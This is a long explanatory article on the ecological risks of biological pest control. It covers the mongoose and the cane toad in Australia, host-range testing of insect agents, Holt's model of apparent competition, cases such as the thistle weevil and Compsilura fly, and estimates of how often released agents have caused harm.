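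Barbados protected mongooses by law from 1881, but in 1905 it began paying threepence for each one killed. F. J. Clarke of the island's agricultural society complained in 1904 that insect-eating birds, toads and lizards had become rare in the cane fields, and that insects were causing heavy losses of sugar. If he was right, insect damage was offsetting part of what planters had gained from rat control.

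The mongoose therefore meets the spread and population tests for a destructive invader. How its damage compares with the rats' is less clear, because people measured the rats' damage in pounds and hardly measured the mongoose's at all. Better poisons had replaced the mongoose for controlling rats in Hawaii's cane fields by 1945, but mongooses still eat native animals.

### The toad's recommendation

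In the 1930s, cane toads had a better reputation as insect-eaters than they had earned in Jamaica in an earlier role. In Queensland, Australia, the greyback cane beetle and French's cane beetle were destroying sugar cane, mostly as grubs that ate the roots. Scientists there heard that toads were successfully eating the beetles that infested cane in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. BlueSci's *Something to declare* suggests that differences between the ecosystems may explain why the toad seemed to work in Puerto Rico but not in Australia.

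As with the wolfsnail, the toad was known to eat the pest, but not whether it would eat enough to control the pest. Queensland also differed because both its cane beetles are native, so they still had their natural enemies, and a newly introduced predator could interfere with those enemies.

In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, an entomologist at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, caught 102 toads in Hawaii. They bred quickly on an experimental farm, and in mid-August he released 2,400 around Gordonvale. According to EBSCO's *Cane Toads in Australia*, nobody had studied whether the toads would control Queensland's beetles or what else they might harm.

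The entomologist Walter Froggatt warned in 1936 that the cane toad "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". The National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads* quotes his reasons: it had no enemies, ate almost anything and bred all year round. His campaign led to an immediate ban on further releases, according to The Conversation's *The toad we love to hate*. The sugar industry lobbied against the ban, and releases resumed.

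Froggatt also said there was no limit to how far west the toads could go. By March 2001 they had reached Kakadu National Park in the Northern Territory, and they have since entered the Kimberley, in the far northwest. PestSmart, an Australian guide to pest animals, puts their range at more than a million square kilometres. The first published survey of their effect on Australian wildlife appeared in 1975, 40 years after the release, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*.

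### Why the cane did not benefit

Researchers took even longer to check whether the toads had helped the sugar growers. In *A famous failure*, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) analysed sugar production and found no significant increase after the release, so the toad, unlike the wolfsnail in Hawaii, did not even appear to have worked.

The scientists hoped that toads would catch the beetles when they came down to the ground to lay their eggs, according to *Debunking myths about cane toad impact*, a Cane Toads in Oz page by Richard Shine's research team. Australians often joke that the scientists forgot that beetles can fly and toads can't, but according to the page they had considered this. The toads presumably ate some beetles, but perhaps not enough.

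Shine and colleagues suggest that the toads also interfered with the beetles' other enemies, in two ways, and encouraged a second pest:

- Toads ate ants that had been preying on the beetles.
- Monitor lizards, which eat cane beetles, died from eating toads.
- Native rats can eat toads without harm, so toads may have increased the number of rats, which also eat cane.

The last of these would be a case of apparent competition between toads and cane. If the suggestions are correct, the release may have left growers worse off. The suggestions are plausible because each is based on known diets, but sugar yields cannot show how much each one mattered or rule out the simpler explanation that toads ate too few beetles.

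### Predators that die from a meal

A cane toad carries poison in its skin, mostly in two large glands behind its head. The poison blocks a molecular pump that heart cells need in order to beat, so an animal that bites or swallows a toad can die of heart failure. Australia has no native toads, and many of its frog-eating predators had never encountered this kind of poison. Shine reviewed the research in *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia* (2010) and concluded that toads harm native animals mainly by poisoning these predators.

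Monitor lizards, known in Australia as goannas, provide the best evidence. *Population-level declines in Australian predators caused by an invasive species* (Doody, Green and colleagues, 2009) reports yearly surveys of three monitor species at two sites from 2001 to 2007, starting before the toads arrived. The yellow-spotted monitor declined by 83 and 96 percent at the two sites, Mertens' water monitor by 87 and 93 percent, and Mitchell's water monitor by 71 and 97 percent. The surveys found no significant decline in freshwater crocodiles, although several had died with toads in their stomachs.

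In *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community* (2017), Doody, Rhind and colleagues repeated the surveys 12 years after the toads arrived. None of the three monitors had begun to recover, and the researchers could no longer find two of them along 630 kilometres of river. One small lizard species that the monitors used to eat had increased by about 500 percent.

Monitor lizards also declined in the Kimberley after the toads arrived. Doody's *Invasional meltdown-under* (2024) reports declines of 97 to 99 percent in two monitor species at three sites, based on camera traps and animal tracks from seven years within an 11-year period. Drought or disease might explain a decline at one site, but probably not declines that followed the toads' spread across northern Australia.

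Some other animals benefited when the monitors declined. *Invasive toads shift predator-prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* reports that water monitors declined by nearly 50 percent over five years. In the same period, the share of young crimson finches that survived to leave the nest rose from 55 to 81 percent, apparently because fewer monitors were raiding the nests.

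At the Kimberley sites, cameras and track counts detected feral cats more than ten times as often five years after the yellow-spotted monitor had disappeared. Cats and large monitors eat similar prey, so by killing monitors the toads may have left more food for the cats. This explanation is less certain than the monitors' decline, because something else could have increased the number of cats. If it is right, one introduced species has helped another, and small native mammals may suffer as a result.

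### Northern quolls

The northern quoll, a small meat-eating marsupial, also dies from eating toads. In *Impacts of invasive cane toads on an Endangered marsupial predator*, Doody, McHenry and colleagues (2021) recorded rapid declines across whole quoll populations as toads arrived. Smaller mammals generally declined too, even though fewer quolls were hunting them.

Toads are only one cause of the quoll's wider decline. Moore reports in *A brief history of the northern quoll (Dasyurus hallucatus)* that the species has lost a substantial part of its range and is now officially endangered, and that mid-sized mammals across northern Australia face threats including feral cats. But an experiment suggests that toads kill quolls directly. Steph O'Donnell, a member of Shine's team, trained young quolls not to eat toads, then radio-tracked trained and untrained animals after release. The trained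 quolls survived. The training should have made little difference if something other than toads had been killing the quolls.

Trembath, of the Australian Museum, proposes another way toads could have harmed mammals. The loss of large reptiles allowed smaller reptiles to increase, and some of these prey on mammals. He presents this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### What toads left alone

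Shine's team has found that many Australian animals cope well with toads. Keelback snakes can eat them safely because their ancestors evolved alongside toads in Asia. Rakali, large native water rats, cut toads open and discard the poisonous organs. Barramundi and some other predators fall ill or dislike the taste, and soon learn to avoid toads.

*Frogs in the spotlight* describes a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain that began before the toads arrived. Toads compete with frogs for food and sometimes eat them, but none of the main frog species was less common at the end of the survey than at the start. The counts of three species changed after the toads arrived, but the survey could not separate the effect of toads from other changes on the floodplain. Shine's team suggests that toads help frogs by poisoning animals that eat frogs, which may offset any harm. *How many of Australia’s ground-nesting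 birds are likely to be at risk* found little sign that toads harm the 80 species of ground-nesting bird that share their range.

The team also reports that most of the affected predators become much more common again in places where toads have lived for decades. Red-bellied black snakes learn slowly, but those born with a reluctance to eat toads, or with some resistance to the poison, survive and pass these traits on. Quoll populations in Queensland are also recovering, and quolls there inherit a tendency to leave toads alone. The team acknowledges that nobody knows whether these species are as common as they were before the toads arrived, because there are no counts from that time.

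This optimism does not extend to every predator. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two large monitor species at 45 sites across the toad's Australian range, some of which toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The lace monitor of the east coast was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other food. Yellow-spotted monitor populations had collapsed and showed no sign of recovery at most sites. Shine was a co-author, so his own research group and Doody's agree about the yellow-spotted monitor. The study compares different places instead of following the same ones for 80 years, but it covers far more time than Doody's surveys.

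Nobody has firmly attributed the extinction of any species to cane toads. Shine's team says that no Australian species is even suspected of having died out because of them. Doody mentions species extinctions when describing the combined effects of toads and feral cats, but does not attribute any to toads. Australia has lost 33 mammal species since 1788, according to *Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline*, so the lack of extinctions attributed to toads does not mean that the country's wildlife is hard to wipe out. The river surveys do suggest two local disappearances.

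The cane toad still meets all three criteria for a destructive invader. It spread far beyond the cane fields and sharply reduced populations of several native predators. It also had no measurable effect on beetle damage to the crop, so there is no benefit to offset the loss of monitor lizards.

### Eating and being eaten

Mongooses provided some of the pest control their importers wanted, but cane toads apparently provided none. Yet there is stronger evidence that mongooses caused extinctions, because they hunted on islands where a species might have nowhere else to live. The species that toads poisoned often had populations beyond the toads' reach, or individuals that would not eat them. A predator like the mongoose can also keep killing prey that has learned to fear it, whereas a monitor lizard that leaves toads alone is safe from their poison.

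A test could also have revealed the danger of the mongoose more easily than that of the toad. The mongoose does its harm mainly by eating other animals, so Espeut could have learned most of what he needed to know by offering his wife's pet mongoose some eggs, chicks and lizards. The toad also eats a great variety of animals, but it does the most harm when other animals eat it. A test of its diet would have shown which insects were at risk, but not the danger to monitors and quolls.

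A ban on foreign generalists, the first recommendation by Louda and colleagues, would have kept out both species. But it would have excluded the toad for its broad diet, not for its poison, and a poisonous specialist could kill the same predators. Detecting that danger requires offering the control agent to animals likely to eat it, as researchers did with birds before the vedalia beetle's release in the Galápagos. The results also depend on which predators are tested. Tests with keelback snakes or mongooses would have made the toad appear harmless, since a mongoose can eat even the toad's poison glands.

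## Whether a specialist enemy is a safe one

A modern regulator would probably refuse the wolfsnail, the mongoose and the cane toad, because each eats many kinds of animal. Regulators today mostly approve specialists, which researchers identify by host-range testing, offering each candidate a series of species other than its target. This safeguard fails if the tests misjudge the diet, if an agent with a narrow diet does harm anyway, or if the diet widens after release.

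### Choosing and testing the species at risk

Because no laboratory can test every plant in a country, weed researchers choose their test plants by centrifugal testing, a method Wapshere published in 1974. They start with the target weed's closest relatives and move on to more distant ones. Specialist insects often recognise their food by particular chemicals, and related plants tend to contain the same ones, so an insect that refuses everything outside the target's genus is unlikely to accept a plant from another family. Researchers also test crops, as well as unrelated plants whose chemistry resembles the target's.

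*A research framework and a mechanistic host-interaction model for insects* (Rafter and Walter, 2025) describes the usual sequence of work on weed agents, which can take 5 to 10 years. Surveyors first record what the insect eats in its native range, checking both the target weed and its relatives. Sometimes they find that a supposed generalist is several look-alike species, each with a narrower diet.

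Quarantine work starts with no-choice trials. Researchers cage the insect with a single test plant, so it must accept the plant or starve. According to van Klinken and Edwards (2002), in *Is host-specificity of weed biological control agents likely to evolve rapidly*, the strictest version uses healthy insects that have never met a host and lasts for their whole lives. In choice trials the cage also holds the target, so researchers can see which plant the insect uses more. They then follow several generations to find out whether a test plant can sustain a population. Where possible, they also set out test plants in the open, where the insect has to find them.

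No-choice trials measure the insect's fundamental host range, which is every species it is genetically able to use. Surveys and open-field trials give an idea of its realised host range, which is the part of the fundamental range that it actually uses in a particular place.

The realised range is usually much smaller. In the wild, an insect finds its host by smell, sight and touch, but a cage test removes most of that search by putting the insect on the plant. Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non target impacts* warns that the difference between the two ranges can lead regulators to reject safe agents. Rafter and Walter prefer to call no-choice trials "confinement tests", because the word "choice" suggests that an insect can weigh up options.

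*Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, compared test results with later field records for five insects that had controlled weeds in the United States. The tests had generally either predicted the risk to other plants accurately or overestimated it. But the researchers picked agents that had already succeeded, so the comparison cannot show how often tests miss a dangerous one. Tests can also underestimate the risk. In Colorado, the weevil *Larinus planus* did far more damage than its tests had suggested.

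When an agent released against a weed attacks another plant, the damage may not last. Rafter and Walter distinguish three cases. In collateral damage, the insects strip the weed during an outbreak and then chew unrelated plants on which they cannot breed. Spillover also happens during outbreaks, but on the weed's close relatives, which still cannot support the agent for long. In sustained attack, the agent lives on the other plant whether or not the weed is nearby. Only sustained attack means that the tests failed to identify a host. In about half of all recorded cases, nearly all of them early ones, researchers had predicted the attack or could have done so. Usually nobody had tested the plant, though any recent programme would have.

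### Testing the enemies of insects

Insects that eat other insects are harder to test than insects that eat weeds. Van Driesche and Reardon (2004) explain why in *Assessing Host Ranges for Parasitoids and Predators Used for Classical Biological Control*, a guide for the US Forest Service. A pest's family may include thousands of native species, many of them known only from museum specimens. Researchers can store plants as seed, but they have to keep test insects as breeding colonies, which takes a lot of labour, and often nobody knows how to rear them.

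Starting with the pest's close relatives and working outward also makes less sense when testing parasitoids. Those that develop inside a living host have to overcome its immune system, which may tie them to related hosts. Those that feed from outside may be freer to attack any host they find in the right place, such as a rolled leaf or a gall, so a test list based only on the pest's family tree could miss the species they are most likely to attack. Test results may also depend on whether the parasitoid is hungry, has mated or has met the pest before, and on the size of the cage.

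Practitioners have nevertheless moved towards enemies with narrower host ranges. *Non-target effects of insect biocontrol agents and trends in host specificity* (Van Driesche and Hoddle, 2016) classified each of 158 parasitoid species introduced between 1985 and 2015 by how closely related its known hosts were, based on a literature search.

| Known hosts of the introduced parasitoids | 1985–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
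|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Several species in one genus | 21% | 27% | 60% |
| A whole family or wider | 50% | 40% | 12% |

In each decade they could not classify another 11 to 12 percent for lack of information. The remainder presumably fell between genus and family.

Almost all of the improvement in the last decade came from parasitoids limited to one genus, while those limited to a single species remained rare. A genus-level specialist may be safe where the pest has no native relatives in its genus, and dangerous where it has several. The figures may also make newer agents look more specialized than they are, because entomologists record parasitoids from pests far more often than from harmless insects, and recent introductions have had less time to be found on other hosts. Van Driesche and Hoddle want researchers to distinguish the hosts an agent uses from those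 whose numbers it reduces, and to check after release whether the quarantine predictions were right.

### Two kinds of enemy

The theoretical case for specialists begins with a distinction that the ecologist William Murdoch and his colleagues drew in 1985. A "search-and-destroy" enemy is a specialist that is good at finding its prey and reduces it to low numbers, then becomes scarce itself because it has little left to eat. A "lying-in-wait" enemy is a generalist that lives on other food while the pest is absent and is already numerous when the pest arrives.

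Murdoch and colleagues asked which enemies control pests, but did not discuss safety. Heimpel and Cock drew out the implications for safety. A search-and-destroy enemy becomes safer the better it works, because its success makes it rare. The broad diet that makes a lying-in-wait enemy useful also endangers other species. They therefore think search-and-destroy enemies are the right kind to import, and lying-in-wait enemies are better left to conservation control, which encourages the ones already present.

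An agent that can eat only its target cannot directly harm other prey. But many approved agents can also feed on a few of the target's relatives, and their safety depends on how many agents the target population supports.

### How one prey species can destroy another

In 1977 the ecologist Robert Holt set out the mathematics of apparent competition, the harm that one prey species does to another by feeding a shared predator. In the simplest version of his model, each prey species grows at this rate:

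growth rate of prey *i* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *a<sub>i</sub>* × *P*

*P* is the number of predators in the area. *r<sub>i</sub>* is the yearly rate at which prey species *i* would grow without predators, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is the attack rate, or how much one predator lowers that growth.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pest has *r* = 2 and *a* = 0.1. Its population holds steady when 2 − 0.1*P* = 0, so *P* = 20. With fewer than 20 predators, the pest multiplies and feeds more of them, and with more than 20, the pest declines and predators starve. The pest therefore supports 20 predators in the long run.

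A native species that the predator attacks just as readily (*a* is again 0.1) but that breeds slowly (*r* = 0.3) can withstand only 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3 predators. With 20 predators present, its growth rate is 0.3 − (0.1 × 20) = −1.7 a year, so only *e*<sup>−1.7</sup>, or about 18 percent, of the population remains after each year. A thousand animals become about 183 after one year, 33 after two and 6 after three. The pest keeps the number of predators at 20 throughout. Slow breeders such as the Pacific tree snails are the most exposed.

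A predator's strong preference for the pest may not save the native species. Suppose it attacks the native species at a fifth of the rate at which it attacks the pest, so that *a* = 0.02. In a choice trial with equal numbers of both prey, five out of six attacks would be on the pest, and an observer might reasonably call the predator a specialist. But the native species would decline by about 10 percent a year, since 0.3 − 0.02 × 20 = −0.1. It can survive alongside 20 predators only if they attack it at a rate below 0.015.

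The model also shows why a more effective agent can be safer. Predators increase at the rate *b* × *a* × *N* − *m*, where *N* is the number of pests, *b* is the number of new predators produced per pest eaten, and *m* is the predators' death rate. The pest population settles where this rate is zero, at *N* = *m* ÷ (*b* × *a*). If the predator were ten times better at catching the pest, with *a* = 1, there would be a tenth as many pests, and they would support 2 predators instead of 20. The slow-breeding native species, still attacked at a rate of 0.1, would then grow by about 10 percent a year.

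The model assumes that only predators limit the prey, that each predator attacks at a constant rate however much it has eaten, and that all the animals mix evenly, with nowhere to hide. It also ignores the food that the native species provides to the predators. Real predators get full, and many concentrate on whichever prey is common at the time. Hiding places or a change of prey could let a native species persist at low numbers where the equation predicts extinction, while chance events could wipe out a small population that the equation predicts will survive. The model therefore explains how harm can occur and which species to worry about, but its numbers can't be used to forecast an extinction.

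### The thistle weevil

*Rhinocyllus conicus* is a Eurasian weevil whose larvae eat the developing seeds in thistle heads. Officials introduced it to North America in 1969 to control musk thistle (*Carduus nutans*) and related weeds, and it cut musk thistle's seed production by more than 90 percent. It counted as a specialist because it attacked only thistles.

Researchers had tested the weevil first, and Louda and colleagues reviewed the results. In Europe the weevil used seven of nine thistle species in the genus *Carduus* and four of 17 in the genus *Cirsium*. In no-choice feeding trials, adults ate 12 of 16 European thistles. Given a choice, they preferred musk thistle leaves to those of nine of 11 other species. Weevils caged with four European thistles, two from each genus, laid eggs and developed fully on all four.

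North America has more than 90 native thistles, all in the genus *Cirsium*. The researchers tested the weevils on only one of them, and only for feeding. The weevils ate its leaves inconsistently.

The results showed a risk, but the researchers expected no serious harm. The weevil generally preferred musk thistle, more of its young died on *Cirsium*, and the adults that emerged from *Cirsium* were 10 percent smaller. The researchers also thought native thistles were too sparse to support many weevils. Some ranchers would have welcomed damage to native thistles.

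Field workers soon found the weevil in native thistles. In California it developed in 17 *Cirsium* species, more than half of those sampled, and three of the 17 were rare. It grew larger on some of the 17 than on *Carduus*, the opposite of the cage result. By 2001 researchers had recorded it on 22 native species across the continent.

The best measurements come from sand prairie in Nebraska, which the weevil reached by 1993. Ecologists there had already shown by experiment that native insects limited Platte thistle's (*Cirsium canescens*) seed production, seedling numbers and population density, so losing more seed would probably mean fewer plants. By 1996 the weevil had reduced seed production by a further 86 percent. The thistle's density in the study plots then fell sharply, as did the numbers of a native fly that feeds in its flower heads.

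The weevil's low preference for *Cirsium* gave little protection. In a choice trial, the insect's favourite food is in the same cage, but the Nebraska sites had no foreign thistles. The weevils must have flown in from elsewhere or bred on the native thistles, and a second native species there also served as a host. Apparent competition could still have contributed if the incoming weevils came from musk thistle elsewhere. The failure came partly from tests that left out nearly all the species at risk and partly from assuming that a less-preferred plant would be safe. Until August 2000, federal regulators listed the weevil among insects that people could move freely between states.

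The weevil would be a safer agent in a country without native thistles. Louda and colleagues make the same point about the cactus moth, which has caused no known harm to other plants in regions where no prickly pears are native. Host-range tests identify the plants an insect can eat, but whether it is safe depends on which of those plants grow where people release it.

### A fly that outlasts its target each summer

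The parasitic fly *Compsilura concinnata* is a generalist that entomologists have reared from at least 180 species of moth, butterfly and sawfly. Its effect on native silk moths is a strong example of apparent competition, because the target pest and the native species are on the trees at different times of year.

The gypsy moth has one generation a year, and its caterpillars feed in early summer. The fly completes its first generation in them and then needs other hosts for two or three more. By late summer few caterpillars are left, but those of the giant silk moths take up to 60 days to grow and are still feeding. Many gypsy moth caterpillars in June can therefore lead to many flies looking for silk moth caterpillars in August.

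Elkinton and Boettner describe their silk moth trials in Massachusetts in Van Driesche and Reardon's guide. They placed 500 newly hatched cecropia caterpillars on 100 black cherry trees, five to a tree. None survived beyond 40 days, so none pupated.

To learn what was killing them, the team put 100 laboratory-reared caterpillars from each of the first three growth stages on nearby trees. About a week later they collected the survivors and reared them indoors to see what emerged. The fly killed 13 percent of the first stage, 27.5 percent of the second and 70 percent of the third. A caterpillar had to escape the fly at all three stages, so the combined death rate was 1 − (0.87 × 0.725 × 0.30), or 81 percent. The team could not test the last two stages because of disease in the laboratory colony, but later work found even higher losses in those stages.

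Five caterpillars on one tree may attract more flies than a lone caterpillar. The team tested this on Cape Cod by putting one or five caterpillars of another silk moth, the polyphemus, on each tree. The flies attacked a smaller share of the lone caterpillars, but that share was still very high, and in some batches they parasitized every caterpillar within a week. They had also parasitized 36 percent of 50 wild caterpillars of the threatened buck moth.

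Results from Virginia were milder. The fly was the main parasitoid of luna moths there, but wasps had parasitized up to 47 percent of the flies that emerged, and a small sample of promethea moths showed no signs of attack.

Elkinton and Boettner consider the fly the most likely cause of the silk moths' decline in the northeast. They doubt the other usual explanations. Forest spraying with DDT ended in the 1960s and the moths did not recover, forest cover in New England has grown over the past century, and the mercury street lamps that some people blamed were in use nationwide. But the evidence for the decline consists of collectors' descriptions, and nobody had measured the survival of cecropia caterpillars before the experiment. The caterpillars in the experiment died far too fast for any population to last. Since the species still lives in the area, attack rates must be lower where the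 moths are scarce.

The fly has done much less to its target. In a ten-year study of wild gypsy moth populations, it never parasitized more than 20 percent of the caterpillars, and that share did not rise when they were abundant. It did better in one-hectare plots that researchers had stocked with gypsy moths, probably because flies gathered there from the surrounding forest. In Holt's model, a control agent is dangerous when it leaves the pest plentiful and also eats other species.

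### Gall flies that fed the mice

Agencies released two gall flies, *Urophora affinis* and *U. quadrafasciata*, in North America to control spotted knapweed. Their larvae live in galls, swellings that form inside the plant's seed heads. The flies are highly specialized and would have passed almost any host-range test, but they became extremely numerous without substantially reducing the knapweed.

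Deer mice eat the flies' larvae. Heimpel and Cock describe the result as enrichment, because the flies turned an abundant weed into abundant food for native predators, which could then put more pressure on their other prey. In Holt's model, the flies correspond to the pest and the mice to the shared predator. As with the cane toad, the problem arose from predators eating the introduced species, so no test of the flies' diet could have detected it.

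Hoddle objected in 2004 that nobody had shown a decline in native species, but Heimpel and Cock later included both flies among their ten harmful control agents, citing 2006 work by Pearson and Callaway. They also included a seed fly, *Mesoclanis polana*, which Australian authorities had released against bitou bush, a South African shrub. This fly, too, was highly specialized and became abundant but did not control the weed. All three agents they list for indirect harm are therefore specialists that did not work, at least at first.

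This pattern matches a theoretical result by Holt and Michael Hochberg (2001), who found that agents pose this kind of risk when they settle at high numbers without suppressing their target. The result also suggests that the harm should ease if an agent later succeeds, because the agent would become rarer and stop feeding the predators. If knapweed is now declining, as it seems to be in Montana, the mice may already have fewer larvae to eat. Regulators would still struggle to prevent this kind of harm, because they would have to predict whether an agent will work, and most agents do not.

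### The argument for reconsidering generalists

Andow, Barratt and colleagues (2020) introduced a special issue of the journal *BioControl* on generalist insects and their relatives as control agents. In that introduction, *Exotic generalist arthropod biological control agents*, they argued that practitioners had overestimated the risks of several generalists and that a list of the species an agent might attack is an inadequate measure of its danger.

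One review of nine well-studied insects questioned whether preferring specialists reduces risk at all. It proposed that the danger to any one native species is greatest when the enemy is nearly but not completely specialized. Such an enemy depends heavily on the pest, builds up large numbers on it, and then attacks the pest's few native relatives. A very broad generalist, by contrast, eats many species but takes only a little of each.

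The thistle weevil fits this account, and so do two parasitic wasps of the cabbage white butterfly. *Cotesia rubecula* attacks almost nothing else in North America and seems to do no harm. The closely related *C. glomerata* also attacks native white butterflies, and researchers have linked it to the shrinking range of one of them. The Chinese mantis is at the other extreme and eats a very wide range of prey. In experiments that compared field plots with and without the mantis, it affected many species, but none strongly.

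The review also defended two ladybirds blamed for displacing native ones. In Utah, native ladybirds nearly vanished from alfalfa fields after the seven-spotted ladybird arrived and reduced the number of aphids. When a researcher restored aphids to their earlier density, the native ladybirds came back, so they had apparently left for lack of food and had not been eaten. If so, their disappearance was a side effect of successful pest control, although nobody knows much about how the species interact in natural habitats.

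Specialists can also cause harm by controlling their target. A leaf beetle released in the western United States in the early 2000s attacks saltcedar, an invasive riverside tree, and has done little direct damage to native plants. But some endangered birds nest in saltcedar and may suffer if the beetle removes it faster than native trees can replace it.

The reviewers admitted that nine hand-picked cases could not settle the matter, and that *Compsilura*, a fairly broad feeder that does great harm, was a counterexample to their argument. Several of their generalists had also arrived by accident. The mantis and the other very broad predator in the sample, a ground beetle, did not harm native species much, but they didn't control pests either, so there would have been no reason to release them. All nine cases were insects, and including the mongoose or the wolfsnail would have made generalists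 look much worse. The reviewers also acknowledged that a generalist can eat too many of a rare, slow-breeding species even when that species is a tiny part of its diet.

In the same issue, Loomans (2020) argued more cautiously, in *Every generalist biological control agent requires a special risk assessment*, that natural enemies differ too much in their biology for a general rule. An assessor therefore has to consider how well each one would establish itself and spread, which hosts it might use, and what direct and indirect effects it would have. Other papers in the issue tested a method of this kind. One found that it could have made decisions on two generalists in New Zealand quicker and cheaper, and another found that eight generalists released in Argentina might be reducing native natural enemies.

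The 2020 argument is a convincing warning that a short host list does not guarantee safety, but it gives much weaker support for releasing generalists. A specialist that attacks only its target species and suppresses it is still the safest kind of agent described so far. The evidence against specialists mostly concerns those that also attack a native relative of the target or fail to control the pest.

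### Whether diets evolve after release

Host-range tests measure what the insects in the quarantine colony eat. If their descendants can evolve a wider diet, the results may not apply to them. Kayri Havens has warned that starving insects may adapt to a different plant.

Whether she is right depends partly on what kind of change she means. Van Klinken and Edwards distinguish two kinds. An insect may become better at using a plant already within its fundamental host range, or it may gain the ability to use a plant it could not use before.

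An insect's preference among the plants it can already use can change quickly. In one American species of checkerspot butterfly, the share of females that preferred to lay eggs on an introduced European weed rose from under 10 percent to over 50 percent in eight years. The butterflies could already use the weed, and selection favoured those that preferred it.

The second kind usually requires several changes at once, in how the insect finds the plant, whether it lays eggs there, and whether its young survive. The brown planthopper's move from a wild grass to rice, some time in the last 250,000 years, involved separate changes in adult feeding, egg-laying and the growth of the young. A single mutation might be enough where only one deterrent chemical protects a plant, but van Klinken and Edwards knew of no such case. Hariet Hinz of CABI told Undark that she thought such jumps very unlikely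 because they require several changes at once. Daniel Gruner, who studies the ash borer's enemies, agreed with Havens that nobody can rule out evolution.

Van Klinken and Edwards searched the record of more than 352 species released against weeds. Critics had cited about 20 "host shifts", but most of these were insects using plants they could have used all along. The researchers found no agent that had attacked a plant outside its known fundamental host range, and only one that might have become better at using a nontarget host.

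In 1946, officials released the leaf beetle *Chrysolina quadrigemina* in California to control St John's wort. In 1975, observers found it on *Hypericum calycinum*, a related plant that highway crews were using along roads. In a laboratory test, larvae from beetles collected on *H. calycinum* survived better on that plant than larvae from beetles collected on St John's wort. But the test used only 30 newly hatched larvae, and the beetle turned up on *H. calycinum* just as people were planting more of it, so it may simply have had more opportunity to feed there.

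More than two decades later, Rafter and Walter reached a similar conclusion. Reviews of 457 releases against weeds, 60 of which led to recorded attacks on other plants, had detected no evolved change in how an agent finds and recognises its hosts. This is good evidence that large jumps are rare. It is less informative about small changes, which can be detected only by comparing the insects genetically or repeating the original tests, and few people have done either. It is also weak evidence about parasitoids and predators, whose host ranges researchers understand less well.

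Agents may also change slightly in particular places. Van Klinken and Edwards argue that while the target is plentiful, most agents live on it, so selection does little to improve their performance on a poorer host. This limit does not apply to a population living where the target is absent, like the thistle weevils in Nebraska. The saltcedar beetle may be worth watching because people released several regional forms that can interbreed, and the hybrids could be less selective than either parent. One early comparison found that established beetles had a weaker preference for saltcedar than beetles from a laboratory colony.

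If evolution mostly changes how an insect uses plants it can already live on, laboratory tests are useful even though practitioners find them too cautious, because they show which plants the insect could later attack. A plant that supports an agent's whole life cycle in a cage may escape attack in the field for decades because the insect prefers other plants or never encounters that one. A regulator who approves the agent because it uses fewer hosts in the field is relying on those preferences and that separation to last.

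## How often released enemies have done serious harm

The thistle weevil and the wolfsnail show that a release can go badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Heimpel and Cock compared their tally of successes with ten harmful control agents and concluded that "the proportion of harmful cases is far less than 1%". They do not say what total this proportion is based on, and the percentage varies widely depending on the total used.

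### The ten agents and the rule for including them

| Control agent | Released against | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Small Indian mongoose | Rats | Direct |
| Mosquitofish (*Gambusia*) | Mosquito larvae | Direct |
| Cane toad | Cane beetles | Direct |
| Rosy wolfsnail | Giant African snail | Direct |
| *Cotesia glomerata*, a parasitic wasp | Cabbage white butterfly | Direct |
| *Compsilura concinnata*, a parasitic fly | Gypsy moth | Direct |
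| *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a weevil | Musk thistle | Direct |
| *Urophora affinis*, a gall fly | Spotted knapweed | Indirect |
| *Urophora quadrifasciata*, a gall fly | Spotted knapweed | Indirect |
| *Mesoclanis polana*, a seed fly | Bitou bush | Indirect |

Heimpel and Cock listed an agent only if it had documented effects on whole native populations and people had deliberately released it, for classical biological control, in the region where it did the harm. The second condition excludes the cactus moth in Florida, the harlequin ladybird in Europe, and *Larinus planus*, a thistle weevil that reached North America by accident. The list also omits the New Guinea flatworm, although snails vanished from Chichijima as it advanced.

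### How the rate changes with the count

The BIOCAT database lists 6,158 introductions of insects against insect pests up to 2010. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) reports 1,517 releases against weeds up to 2008. Ten harmful agents in these 7,675 introductions is a rate of 0.13 percent.

However, four of the ten harmful species (the mongoose, the mosquitofish, the toad and the wolfsnail) are not insects, and neither count includes releases of animals like them. That leaves six harmful insects. The calculation also counts each harmful species once, however many places it damaged, but counts every release of a harmless one. The mongoose, for example, is one entry even though people released it on at least 45 islands.

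It is more consistent to compare the number of harmful species with the number of species released. BIOCAT lists 2,384 insect species released against insects, and the weed releases involved 416 more.

| Harmful agents | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 7,675 introductions against insects and weeds | 0.13% |
| The six insects | 2,800 insect species released | 0.21% |
| The two insects released against insects | 2,384 insect species | 0.08% |
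| The four insects released against weeds | 416 insect species | 0.96% |
| All ten | 283 pests and weeds at least partly controlled | 3.5% |

The recorded rate for weed control agents is more than ten times the rate for enemies of insects, even though practitioners tested weed agents far more thoroughly. Weed agents may be more dangerous, but a more likely explanation is that botanists notice a damaged thistle sooner than entomologists notice a missing moth. If so, the 0.08 percent rate for enemies of insects is low more because people rarely looked for harm than because those agents were safe.

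All these rates except the last include agents that died out soon after release. Only about a third of the introductions in BIOCAT led to establishment, and an insect that never establishes can hardly do lasting harm. The rate among insects that did establish must therefore be higher, perhaps three times as high.

The last row compares the number of harmful agents with the number of targets controlled, and excludes failures. The ratio is one harmful agent for every 28 targets. Insects controlled all 283 of those targets, so a fairer comparison counts only the six harmful insects, which equal 2.1 percent of the number of targets.

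An average over all releases can also hide a group that did far worse. There are about 60 recorded introductions of the wolfsnail and the New Guinea flatworm, some accidental. Nobody has shown that either predator controlled the giant African snail anywhere, and on several islands they devastated the native snails. Not all the introductions did harm. In the Seychelles the wolfsnail barely spread, and a search of its range on Mahé in 2011 found one old shell. But an official considering a predatory snail would have learned nothing useful from the success of ladybirds and parasitic wasps.

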